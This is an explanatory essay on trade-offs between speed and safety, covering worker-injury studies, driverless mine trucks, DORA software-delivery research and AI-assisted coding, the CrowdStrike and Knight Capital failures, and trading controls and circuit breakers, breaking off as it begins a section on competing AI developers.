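### Do safer firms last longer?

In *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, Pagell and colleagues (2020) studied more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years. They found that organisations with safe workplaces were generally less likely to survive and didn't last as long. The organisations with the best prospects of survival gained most from not providing a safe workplace.

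Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds* gives the study period as 1989 to 2014. A business that changed owners but kept operating counted as a survivor. The researchers judged safety partly from injury claims, and Gaskell, a blogger who summarised the study, writes that firms with claims survived 56% longer than those without. High claim costs, however, could seriously damage a firm's chances of survival.

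Some of this pattern could arise even if safety had no effect on survival, because a firm that lasts longer has more time to record an injury. If the chance of a claim is 5% each year, a firm that closes after two years has about a 10% chance of having had one, compared with 64% for a firm that lasts 20 years. Large firms may also survive longer for unrelated reasons, and they have more workers who can get hurt. The conclusion depends on how well the statistical model corrects for age and size.

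The data couldn't show why firms with claims survived longer, according to Oregon State University's summary, *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* (2020). One plausible reason is that unsafe firms save money or work faster. EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the ‘Cost of Doing Business’ at Some Companies?* reports that Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel linked heavier workloads and more injuries to pressure to meet investors' earnings expectations, which fits this explanation.

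The two studies are compatible. Levine and colleagues measured what happened when an inspector visited, while Pagell and colleagues compared firms that had operated more or less safely for years. The same firm could gain from one safety measure and lose from another, as in this made-up example where each injury costs the firm $20,000 and the injured worker another $30,000.

| Change | Effect on injuries per year | Firm's yearly gain | Workers' yearly gain |
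|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a guard that costs $5,000 a year | 1 fewer | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Work faster, adding $100,000 a year in profit before injury costs | 3 more | $40,000 | −$90,000 |

An inspector who makes the firm fit the guard reduces injuries and raises profit. This is the kind of saving that Porter and van der Linde expected from environmental rules. But the firm also profits from the faster pace, because its workers bear most of the cost of the extra injuries. If it had to pay the full $50,000 for each one, the faster pace would reduce its profit by $50,000 a year. A firm can therefore overlook a safety measure that would raise its profit and still profit from a faster pace that injures more workers.

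Neither study measured operating speed or looked specifically at automated workplaces. Their findings concern firms' incentives, and Amazon's internal studies suggest that similar incentives apply where robots set the pace.

### Driverless trucks in mines

Driverless mine trucks take people out of the cab. Mine's *Autonomous mining* reports that in 2016, two Rio Tinto mines in Western Australia became the first in the world to transport iron ore in driverless trucks.

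Much of the productivity argument for driverless mine trucks is that they don't stop for meals or shift changes. If those stops keep a crewed truck idle for two hours a day, removing them would add about 9% to its running time. But a mine may also widen its roads, buy newer trucks or reorganise its digging when it automates, and an operator's before-and-after figures for tonnes moved would include the effects of those changes. Operators also have a commercial reason to publish their best results.

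*Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the state's safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a night-shift collision between a driverless truck and a water cart driven by a person. A control room operator had sent the truck through a right turn that existed in the control system but had no sign or marking on the ground. The water cart's driver didn't know the truck was about to turn.

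In another incident, a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two driverless trucks stopped, as the safety rules required. AMSJ's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks* reports that both trucks unexpectedly drove forward as workers tried to board them for manual recovery. Stopping when the signal fails is a sensible rule, but here it brought people close to machines they normally stay away from. The separation rules for factory robots don't solve this problem, because somebody has to approach the truck to recover it.

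WorkSafe WA (2025) recommends that mines define the states in which people can safely approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field. It also recommends reliable communication networks and asks mines to consider moving stopped trucks by remote control. More reliable networks would improve both speed and safety, because trucks would stop less often and fewer people would have to walk up to them.

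These reports help engineers find hazards, but they can't show whether driverless trucks are safer than crewed ones. That would require counting incidents per hour or per tonne for both kinds of truck, under the same reporting rules. Independent research started late. *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), a doctoral thesis completed four years after the Rio Tinto milestone, was by its own account the first evaluation of such incidents at a mine. It compared the causes of incidents with workers' experiences. This can explain how people lose control of a situation, but not how often they would have done so with crewed trucks.

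Serious accidents are rare, so a single mine might need years to show that it has reduced them, even with good records. For the same reason, a million test miles are little evidence of a highway truck's safety. Several mines could show an improvement sooner by pooling their records, if they published operating hours and collisions for both crewed and driverless trucks.

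## Can software be changed faster without failing more often?

Software provides much more data than mining on whether working faster means failing more, because a busy software team can release several changes a day and see some of them fail within the hour, while a mine may go years without a serious accident. The speed here is mostly rollout speed.

Gene Kim, who worked on the research that became DORA, recalls in the foreword to its 2025 report that releasing software once took hundreds of manual steps. Releases were so disruptive that teams dared to do them only once a year. By 2015, Amazon was releasing software 136,000 times a day.

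### What DORA measures

DORA scores teams on three measures of throughput and two of instability. The last column gives some of the answers from its 2025 survey.

| Measure | What it covers | Answers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time (throughput) | Time from committing a change to running it for users | 24% under a day |
| Deployment frequency (throughput) | How often the team releases | 23% at least daily |
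| Recovery time (throughput) | Time to restore service after a failed release | 57% under a day |
| Change fail rate (instability) | Share of releases that need immediate repair | 38% above 16% |
| Rework rate (instability) | Share of releases that are unplanned fixes | 47% above 16% |

Recovery time counts towards throughput, so a high throughput score can partly reflect how quickly a team recovers from failures, not just how quickly it changes software.

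### Seven groups of teams

DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. It sorted them into seven groups based on throughput, instability and six other factors such as burnout and product quality.

| Group, as DORA names it | Share | Throughput | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonious high-achievers | 20% | Good | Good |
| Pragmatic performers | 20% | Above average | Good |
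| Constrained by process | 17% | Inefficient processes take up their effort | Good |
| Stable and methodical | 15% | Low | Good |
| Legacy bottleneck | 11% | Regular updates | Poor |
| Foundational challenges | 10% | Low | Poor |
| High impact, low cadence | 7% | Low | Poor |

About 40% of respondents belong to the two groups that do well on both speed and stability. This is DORA's main evidence for calling the trade-off a myth, and it suggests that many other teams could improve one without worsening the other. The 17% who have stable systems but inefficient processes are the most likely to gain speed with little loss of stability.

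DORA also says the "high impact, low cadence" group shows the danger of "speed without stability". But that group is slow as well as unstable, so it isn't evidence about fast, unstable teams. The "legacy bottleneck" group is a closer example, because its teams release regularly on unstable systems. The "high impact, low cadence" group also reports strong products and little friction at work, which is some evidence against the idea that instability ruins everything else.

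### Better teams are faster, but speeding up may still hurt

The same report finds that people who use AI more have higher throughput and higher instability. The year before, DORA had estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. DORA changed how it measures adoption between the two surveys, so comparing them doesn't show how much the effect changed.

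The finding that speed and stability go together and the finding that AI raises throughput but makes releases less stable can both be true, as an example with two hypothetical teams shows.

| Team | Releases a week | Share that fail | Failed releases a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker team, usual pace | 5 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Weaker team, sped up | 10 | 25% | 2.5 |
| Stronger team, usual pace | 40 | 4% | 1.6 |
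| Stronger team, sped up | 60 | 6% | 3.6 |

The stronger team always works faster and has a lower failure rate, so speed and stability will go together in a survey that compares the teams. But each team fails more often when it speeds up. If both sped up by adopting AI, a survey would link AI with higher throughput and higher instability, as DORA's did.

A manager who sees only the comparison between teams might tell the weaker team to release twice as often. Its failure rate would then rise to 25% instead of falling towards 4%. To release more often and fail less, the team would have to copy whatever makes the stronger team better, such as its tests or the way it divides up its code.

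These numbers show that DORA's findings are compatible, but not that real teams behave this way. DORA surveyed people at a single point in time, so it didn't observe any team speeding up. Even its AI result compares different people, after adjusting for their traits, environment and processes. DORA cautions that these comparisons may not identify causes.

Trust in AI could also affect the result, because DORA's adoption score combines how much people rely on AI, how often they use it and how much they trust its output. People who trust the output may check it less carefully, which could partly explain the link between the score and instability.

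The answers are also self-reported. DORA cites an experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19% while the developers believed they had become 20% more efficient. People can probably report their release frequency more accurately than their productivity, because they can check a log. But a team with poor monitoring may miss some of its failures and so appear more stable than it is.

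DORA found no evidence that instability did less harm where people used AI more. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. DORA was testing an argument, made by some people, that instability matters less when AI also helps teams fix faults quickly.

Harvey (2025), who leads the DORA programme, writes in *DORA 2025*, his review of the year, that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability in organisations with weak foundations. He told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised to see throughput improve first, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability "kind of comes second". This resembles Rasmussen's account of drift, though Harvey expects stability to catch up.

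### Why small changes help

Kim writes in the foreword that DORA's early research linked reliability with smaller, more frequent releases. Some of this link is arithmetic. If each edit to a program has a 1% chance of containing a fault, a release that bundles 20 edits has an 18% chance of containing at least one, while a release with a single edit has a 1% chance. A team can therefore cut its change fail rate from 18% to 1% by releasing each edit separately, even if its code is no better and the expected number of faults across the 20 edits is still 0.2.

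Small releases help most when something breaks. If a release contains only one edit, an engineer knows where to look. Finding the faulty edit among 20 takes four or five tests, even if each test rules out half of the remaining edits. The engineer can also withdraw a single edit without taking 19 good ones away from users.

Small releases are practical only if each one takes little work. If a release takes two hours of manual work, 20 releases take 40 hours. If automated tests and release tools cut the work to three minutes, 20 releases take one hour. Automation and small releases are therefore complements in the economists' sense. Automation makes small releases more valuable, and small releases make a failed test more useful because there are fewer possible causes.

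Fast releases can also make a system safer directly, because they let a team deliver fixes quickly without skipping checks. A team that can test and release a change in 15 minutes can deliver a fix in that time with every check in place, while a team that needs two weeks to release a change must either take two weeks to deliver the fix or skip its usual checks.

The 2025 survey gives these ideas some support. Where teams worked in small batches, AI use was more strongly linked to good products, but slightly less strongly linked to people's sense of their own effectiveness. Where people often undid changes, AI use was more strongly linked to team performance. DORA notes that relying on undoing changes doesn't directly reduce instability, which makes sense because undoing a bad release limits the harm but doesn't prevent the failure.

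Kim also describes an AI pilot at Adidas. Teams that could change their part of the software independently and quickly see the results became 20% to 30% more productive. Teams whose work was tied to the company's central business software gained little or nothing. The software's structure seems to have limited the gains from faster coding.

Gradual release adds another protection. A company with a million users might send an update to 1% of them, watch for an hour and then send it to the rest. If the update crashes every device, it affects 10,000 users instead of a million. But a fault that affects one user in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first group. Gradual release is therefore good at limiting severe, widespread failures but much less effective at catching rare ones. It also misses faults that take longer than an hour to show, such as slow damage to stored data.

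### Approval by an outside board

Many companies have a change-approval board that meets regularly to decide which changes may go ahead. In earlier surveys, DORA's researchers found that teams needing approval from an outside manager or board delivered more slowly, and their changes failed no less often. The researchers recommended review by a colleague on the same team, backed by automated tests.

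Waiting for a board to approve changes can make releases riskier because changes pile up. Suppose a team makes 10 edits each working day, each with a 1% chance of a fault. If it releases every day, about 10% of its releases contain a fault. If it waits for a board that meets every two weeks, each release contains 100 edits and has a 63% chance of containing a fault. Board members may also know too little about the code to easily find what the team has missed.

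However, comparing change fail rates can make a board look worse than it is. If the board catches a fifth of the faults, 55% of its team's large releases still contain at least one. The team that releases daily has a change fail rate of only 10%, but over two weeks it sends users an average of 1.0 faults, against 0.8 for the team with the board.

Cause and effect are also unclear, because companies may set up boards when their software is risky or after it has already failed badly. DORA's finding is good evidence that boards are slow, and a reason to doubt that they help much, but it doesn't show that all outside checks are useless. An outside inspector could examine a random sample of changes after release, without delaying any of them.

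### Google's error budget

Google's reliability engineers accept that changing a service will sometimes break it, and decide beforehand how much failure to allow. A service with a 99.9% availability target can be unavailable for 0.1% of the time, which gives the team an "error budget" of 43.2 minutes every thirty days. The team can keep releasing changes until failures use up the budget. It then stops ordinary releases and works on reliability until the service is back within its target.

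The budget gives developers a reason to care about stability, because failures now reduce the number of releases they can make. Better safeguards can also let them release faster within the same budget. If 2% of releases fail and each failure takes the service down for 6 minutes, the average release uses 0.12 minutes of the budget.

| Safeguard | Average budget used per release | Releases possible in 30 days |
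|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 minutes | 360 |
| Undo failures in 3 minutes | 0.06 minutes | 720 |
| Also release to 10% of users first | 0.006 minutes | 7,200 |

The last row assumes that the team catches every failure at the 10% stage and that an outage for a tenth of users uses a tenth of the budget. Other failures, such as broken hardware, would also use some of the budget.

A team that uses a new safeguard to release 20 times as often gives up the whole gain in stability. This is deliberate risk compensation, but the budget sets a limit that everyone can see. The budget does much of what Rasmussen recommended, which was to make the safety boundary visible and let people work near it. The budget fails if managers can extend it whenever a deadline approaches.

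An error budget suits failures that are frequent, measurable and easy to repair. A release that leaks every customer's medical records might cause no downtime and so use none of the budget. For that kind of harm, a team needs rules that it can't relax in order to release more often.

### CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed, which disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. The update was a small data file that CrowdStrike's software used to recognise new kinds of attack. The software was set up to receive 21 inputs but received only 20, and crashed when it tried to read the missing one. A fault in an automatic checker had allowed the file to pass.

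The file shows that a small change can be unsafe. CrowdStrike released its main software in stages but sent these data files to everyone at once to protect customers quickly. If it had sent this file to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. But many of the crashed computers couldn't start up and download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand, in some cases days later. By contrast, a website's owner can usually restore the old version for every user at once, because the software runs on the owner's machines.

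Some of the missing safeguards would barely have slowed the release. A test on a few ordinary Windows computers would probably have exposed the fault within minutes. Gradual release does involve a trade-off, because the customers who receive an update last stay exposed to new attacks for longer. An hour's delay seems a minor drawback for most updates, though a company might reasonably shorten it during a fast-moving attack. After the failure, CrowdStrike began releasing these files in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

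DORA's measures would barely reflect such an event, because the change fail rate does not measure how severe each failure is. A company that issued 1,000 updates a year and had one failure like this would have a change fail rate of 0.1%, which would put it in the survey's best band.

### What happened when AI doubled the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study used records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and measured output by the pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the main program.

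The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same months. They cautiously estimate that AI increased output by about 46%. This comparison comes closer than DORA's survey to showing what happens when the same people speed up, although developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it.

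Failure rates didn't clearly rise. Engineers "revert" a change when they undo it after it has joined the main program. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and a developer's own share didn't increase after they adopted AI. This company's reverts don't show the pattern in the invented example, where each team failed more often when it sped up. Reverts per developer still rose by a factor of 1.4, because developers made so many more changes.

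He and colleagues caution that counting reverts misses many defects, outages and long-term problems. Developers may also fix a fault by writing new code instead of undoing the old, especially when AI makes new code easy to produce. Bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests overall. Some of these fixes may have addressed old faults, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The results are stronger evidence against a sudden collapse in quality than against a slow decline.

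The company also released its code with less human scrutiny. Pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 but reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company relied more on automatic review to keep the queue from growing, and the share of pull requests reviewed this way rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The company also moved away from working in small batches, as the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

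Other researchers have also found that human review has declined. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including many prominent AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers were making 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes than they had made on changes in early 2024. They were making 54% fewer on changes without traceable AI use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in open-source projects, most changes made by people working with AI were closed without any explicit review.

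A company's revert rate could stay level after it cuts back on reviewing changes for two reasons. Reviewers may have been spending time on changes that didn't need review. Or the company may be reducing its safety margin, with effects that haven't shown yet. To find out which, it could have experts closely examine a random sample of unreviewed changes and count the serious faults.

One large dataset does suggest more failures. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development* reports figures from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams, on about 22,000 developers over two years. The chance that a merged change would cause an incident for users more than tripled, and changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%. A team that also doubled its number of changes would have more than six times as many incidents. Faros AI has a commercial interest in the finding,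 and factors other than AI may also have changed over the two years. Still, incidents matter more directly to users than reverts do, so the steady revert rate at one well-equipped company shouldn't outweigh these figures.

Writing code faster doesn't necessarily mean releasing software faster. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that coding activity rose far more than releases. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that developers merged 98% more pull requests while their organisations' delivery measures stayed flat. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size. A manager who counts only pull requests may think the company has doubled its speed when much of the new work is waiting for review.

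Mittelstand Cafe's German article *KI-generierter Code verschiebt den Aufwand vom Schreiben zum Prüfen* describes a March 2026 DORA analysis, which found that the time people save by writing code with AI goes into checking it. DORA's next annual survey is still to come, according to the article. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) discusses a DORA publication from May that describes a dip in productivity for one to three months before output climbs. A company that expects immediate gains may be tempted to cut back on checking during that dip.

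InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify revised its testing, monitoring and capacity to undo releases as its output grew. If the number of changes doubles and the same share of them fail, engineers who used to undo 10 bad releases a month will have to undo 20. If they can't keep up, failures will last longer.

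## What did controls on automated trading cost and prevent?

A trading firm usually can't undo a mistaken purchase the way a software company can often withdraw a bad release. Exchanges sometimes cancel trades made at absurd prices, but otherwise the firm has to sell the shares, often at a loss. When a computer is sending 1,000 orders a second, that loss can grow large before anyone finds its cause.

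### Knight Capital

In 2012, Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates that trading, reconstructed the firm's failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order, but in 2005 engineers moved the counter and didn't retest the function. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending orders indefinitely.

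In July 2012, Knight's engineers wrote code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. They meant it to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. They installed the code in stages over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked. Releasing in stages didn't expose the mistake, because no orders would use the switch until the programme started.

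From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them, so nobody acted before the market opened at 9:30. Seven of the eight servers then handled their orders correctly, but the eighth turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, had sold short another $3.15 billion, and lost more than $460 million.

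Staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those too because incoming orders still used the switch. Undoing a release is usually a good remedy, but they had undone only half of the change.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. If the unwanted positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within a second. At the same ratio of loss to position, Knight would have lost about $140,000, plus any losses on orders already sent. A stop after one minute would have kept the loss to about $10 million.

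The SEC also thought that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the event. The check would have delayed the rollout by perhaps an hour without delaying trading. Knight had reason to look for gaps in its controls, since it had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live quotes. It corrected that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

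### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

Knight was already violating Rule 15c3-5, the market-access rule, which the SEC adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The SEC adopted it largely because of "naked" access, in which brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without any check. By one estimate, naked access accounted for 38% of daily US share trading. The SEC gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

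The rule requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the exchange. The checks must reject orders that would exceed a preset financial limit for the customer or the broker, have a price or size that looks wrong, or appear to be duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control the checks itself, so a customer can't loosen them to trade faster. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

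Knight's chief executive signed such a certificate five months before the failure. Its wording was defective, but the weak review behind it mattered more. Staff had listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering how the router itself might malfunction. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, under 3% of what it had already lost, in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule.

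The SEC expected the rule to cost 1,375 brokers a total of about $114 million at first and $113 million a year afterwards, or roughly $82,000 a year each. Some firms said they would have to spend $1 million a year or more. The SEC replied that most brokers already had nearly everything they needed, which kept the average low. Knight's loss would have paid for about four years of checks across the whole industry at the SEC's estimate, or four months if every broker had spent $1 million a year.

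Neither comparison shows whether the rule was worth its cost. The rule didn't prevent Knight's loss, and when a check stops a runaway program in its first second, there is usually no public record of how much damage the program could have done. Newer cost figures don't help much. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*, the SEC's 2025 estimate for outside hardware and software was about $20,500 per broker, the same as in 2010, so the figure looks carried forward rather than remeasured. The total fell from $28 million to $10 million because the SEC now counts fewer brokers, about 500.

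Exchanges also offer their own checks. PolicyRisk's *NYSE Brokers Get Risk Remote Control Upgrade* describes a New York Stock Exchange plan to extend its risk controls to brokers on its trading floor by mid-2026, except for three controls on individual stocks.

### How much delay the checks add

The SEC accepted that its rule would slow orders and might reduce trading. A-Team Insight's *Delaying The Inevitable* reports that, around the July 2011 deadline, several large banks claimed their checks took only two or three microseconds (millionths of a second). Fixnetix, a supplier, claimed to run more than 20 checks in under a tenth of a microsecond. Markets Media's *Market Access Rule a Byproduct of High Speed Trading* describes the delay from specialised chips as close to zero.

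These claims all come from companies with products to sell or from the trade press, and none is an independent measurement. But they could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion for ordinary investors. At 1,000 orders a second, orders are a millisecond apart, and a 30-microsecond check would take up 3% of that time.

Trading firms cared about microseconds because of their rivals. Suppose two firms react to the same news, and a check takes 3 microseconds.

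| Who has to run the check | Firm A's order arrives after | Firm B's order arrives after | Who trades first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 microseconds | 10 microseconds | A |
| Only A | 11 microseconds | 10 microseconds | B |
| Both | 11 microseconds | 13 microseconds | A |

If only one of two competing firms checks its orders, it loses the trade. If both run the check, the result is the same as with no checks, only 3 microseconds later. The broker Wedbush argued in its letter to the SEC that filters on all orders would remove the speed difference and so encourage firms to use them. The SEC similarly worried that, without a rule, competition could force brokers to offer unfiltered ("naked") access even if they had refused to because it was dangerous.

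The rule didn't slow every firm by the same amount. A-Team Insight expected the big firms to build the fastest checks and smaller ones to rent somewhat slower versions. As a result, firms competed on speed partly by running the compulsory checks faster.

### The five-second pause

Checks on each firm's orders can't prevent a crash in which many firms trade within their limits and drive prices down together. On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and then recovered. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports the investigation by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

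US regulators found that a large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program targeted a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts, then traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers had appeared who would hold the contracts.

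At 2:45:28 p.m., the futures fell by more than 1% in half a second. About half of that drop came in the last five milliseconds, as falling prices set off "stop" orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. The exchange, CME, had software designed to detect such chains of stop orders, and it paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

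The regulators' staff wrote that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five-second pause, and that a pause can give traders time to reconsider and reset their programs. They didn't claim that the pause alone caused the recovery. CME Group (2010) went further, describing the pause as "ultimately leading to the market rally". In a separate account, CME Group pointed out that the futures stopped falling at the pause, while shares, which had no such mechanism, kept falling.

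That contrast is suggestive, but CME was defending its own product and the comparison covers a single afternoon. An automatic pause comes after an extreme fall, when low prices are already attracting buyers, so some recoveries would follow even if pauses did nothing. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the two regulators thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after major news. A few seconds may be enough for new buyers to arrive when prices fall because computers are reacting to one another, but after a bank fails, people need longer to work out what its shares are worth.

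In the stock market, some trades went through at a penny because firms required to quote prices at all times had entered absurd ones as placeholders. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The SEC worked with the exchanges to introduce automatic halts for individual stocks, and within five months, mistaken orders had triggered halts in the shares of the Washington Post Company and Progress Energy.

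### When halts do harm

A later version of those halts worked badly on 24 August 2015, when US share prices fell sharply at the opening. Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds, for at least five minutes each time. Many of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. When some shares in the basket were halted, traders couldn't tell what the fund was worth or protect themselves against a loss, so many stopped trading. Some funds' prices then fell far below the value of their holdings, and exchanges halted those funds too. A pause can loosen what Perrow called tight coupling, but these halts cut only some of the links between markets.

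China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted only four trading days. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped all share trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when shares traded for less than half an hour. That morning, the index reached the 7% limit within about two minutes of the first halt ending. The regulator suspended the system that evening.

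Many people blamed the "magnet effect". A trader who plans to sell this afternoon may sell now if a halt looks likely, because they might not be able to sell later. If enough traders do this, they push the price to the limit and cause the halt. Subrahmanyam (1994) set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*.

It is hard to measure, because a price that has fallen 4% on bad news may well fall another 1% with no limit anywhere near. Studies have reached different results:

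- *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that prices in Taiwan sped up as they approached the upper daily limit, with only weak evidence for the lower one.
- *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction.
- *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that pauses in US stocks helped the market find a new price, but that volatility and trading costs rose afterwards.

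The rush may depend on what traders stand to lose, which would explain the difference between Taiwan and Spain. A five-minute auction is a minor inconvenience, but a market closure can leave sellers unable to trade until the next day. China's second limit had severe consequences and was only two percentage points beyond the first. In the US, a 7% fall triggers a 15-minute halt, and the next threshold is 13%. Four such halts occurred in March 2020, and the fall did not reach 13% on any of those days. On its own, China's experience is still weak evidence for the magnet effect, because the currency was falling that week and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

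### Races that nobody needs to win

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that much of the demand for speed arises because most exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose a firm offers to sell shares at £10.02, and public news then raises their value to £10.10. The firm tries to cancel its offer while its rivals try to buy at the old price, and whichever request reaches the exchange first succeeds.

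If N firms are equally fast, the one making the offer avoids the loss only 1 time in N. With five firms, it loses 8p a share four times out of five, or 6.4p on average. If this happens once for every 20 shares it sells to ordinary investors, it must charge them about 0.3p more per share to break even. Buying faster equipment doesn't help once its rivals have done the same.

Budish and his co-authors compared the prices of E-mini futures and a fund that tracks the same index. In 2005, a typical gap between the two prices lasted 97 milliseconds. By 2011, traders were closing it in 7, but the profit from each gap had hardly changed. One company had spent about $300 million on a cable between Chicago and the New York area that saved three milliseconds on a round trip.

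Their remedy is to collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and fill them together at a single price. A firm that is 100 microseconds faster than its rivals then gains from its speed only if news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, which is 0.1% of the time. Otherwise its rivals' orders join the same auction, so the firms have to compete on price, and most of the benefit goes to the firm whose offer was out of date.

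*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured how often firms race each other to trade, using every message sent to the London Stock Exchange for large British stocks over nine weeks in 2015. Counting races requires these messages because ordinary market data omit the orders that arrived too late. The paper found about one race a minute in each of the largest stocks. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, so a check that delayed only one firm by three microseconds could easily have changed who won. Races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

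The average prize for winning a race was tiny. Spread over all trading, races cost about 0.0042% of the amount traded, or 42p on a trade of £10,000. Aquilina and his co-authors estimate that ending races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%, and that races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The $5 billion is a transfer from slower traders to faster ones. The waste is what firms spend trying to win it, which competition could push up towards the same amount.

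### Objections to slowing the market

Some of the speed of automated trading is useful. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) found that automation on the New York Stock Exchange narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large stocks. A firm that can update its quotes quickly takes less risk and can offer better prices. But this is stronger evidence for replacing people with computers than for cutting a computer's response time from 10 microseconds to 9.

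Frequent auctions would also make it harder to trade on two exchanges at once, because a firm might buy on one and have to wait to sell on the other. If only one exchange adopted them, traders who profit from speed could go elsewhere. Exchanges also earn money by renting space near their own computers and selling fast data, so they have little reason to end the race for speed. Taiwan's exchange made the opposite change in 2020, replacing auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. Nobody has yet tested a switch from continuous trading to auctions across a whole national market at the intervals Budish and his co-authors have in mind.

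Delaying all orders equally does not end a race by itself. The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a long coil of fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. Two orders that enter the coil a microsecond apart are still a microsecond apart when they leave it, so the faster firm still wins. The delay protects some investors because IEX updates the prices of certain resting orders without this delay. Auctions go further by making small differences in arrival time irrelevant.

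In a market where firms profit from being faster than one another, a three-microsecond check on every firm's orders can improve safety with very little harm to investors. If everybody's orders arrive slightly later, a pension fund still gets its shares at about the same price. That depends on the delay being short and roughly equal for all firms, and on speed mattering mostly in comparison with rivals. The second condition doesn't hold for a driverless car's brakes, where an extra tenth of a second lengthens the stopping distance however slow the other cars are. A trading firm that adds the delay alone may lose business to its rivals, so a regulator or an exchange may need to impose it on everyone.

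## Do competing AI developers have to choose between speed and safety?

Trading firms can all accept the same short delay if a regulator imposes it. AI developers also compete to be first, but no regulator sets their pace, so each has to judge how cautious it can be while its rivals keep working. The speed at stake is mainly how quickly developers roll out their systems.

### A race in which safety costs speed

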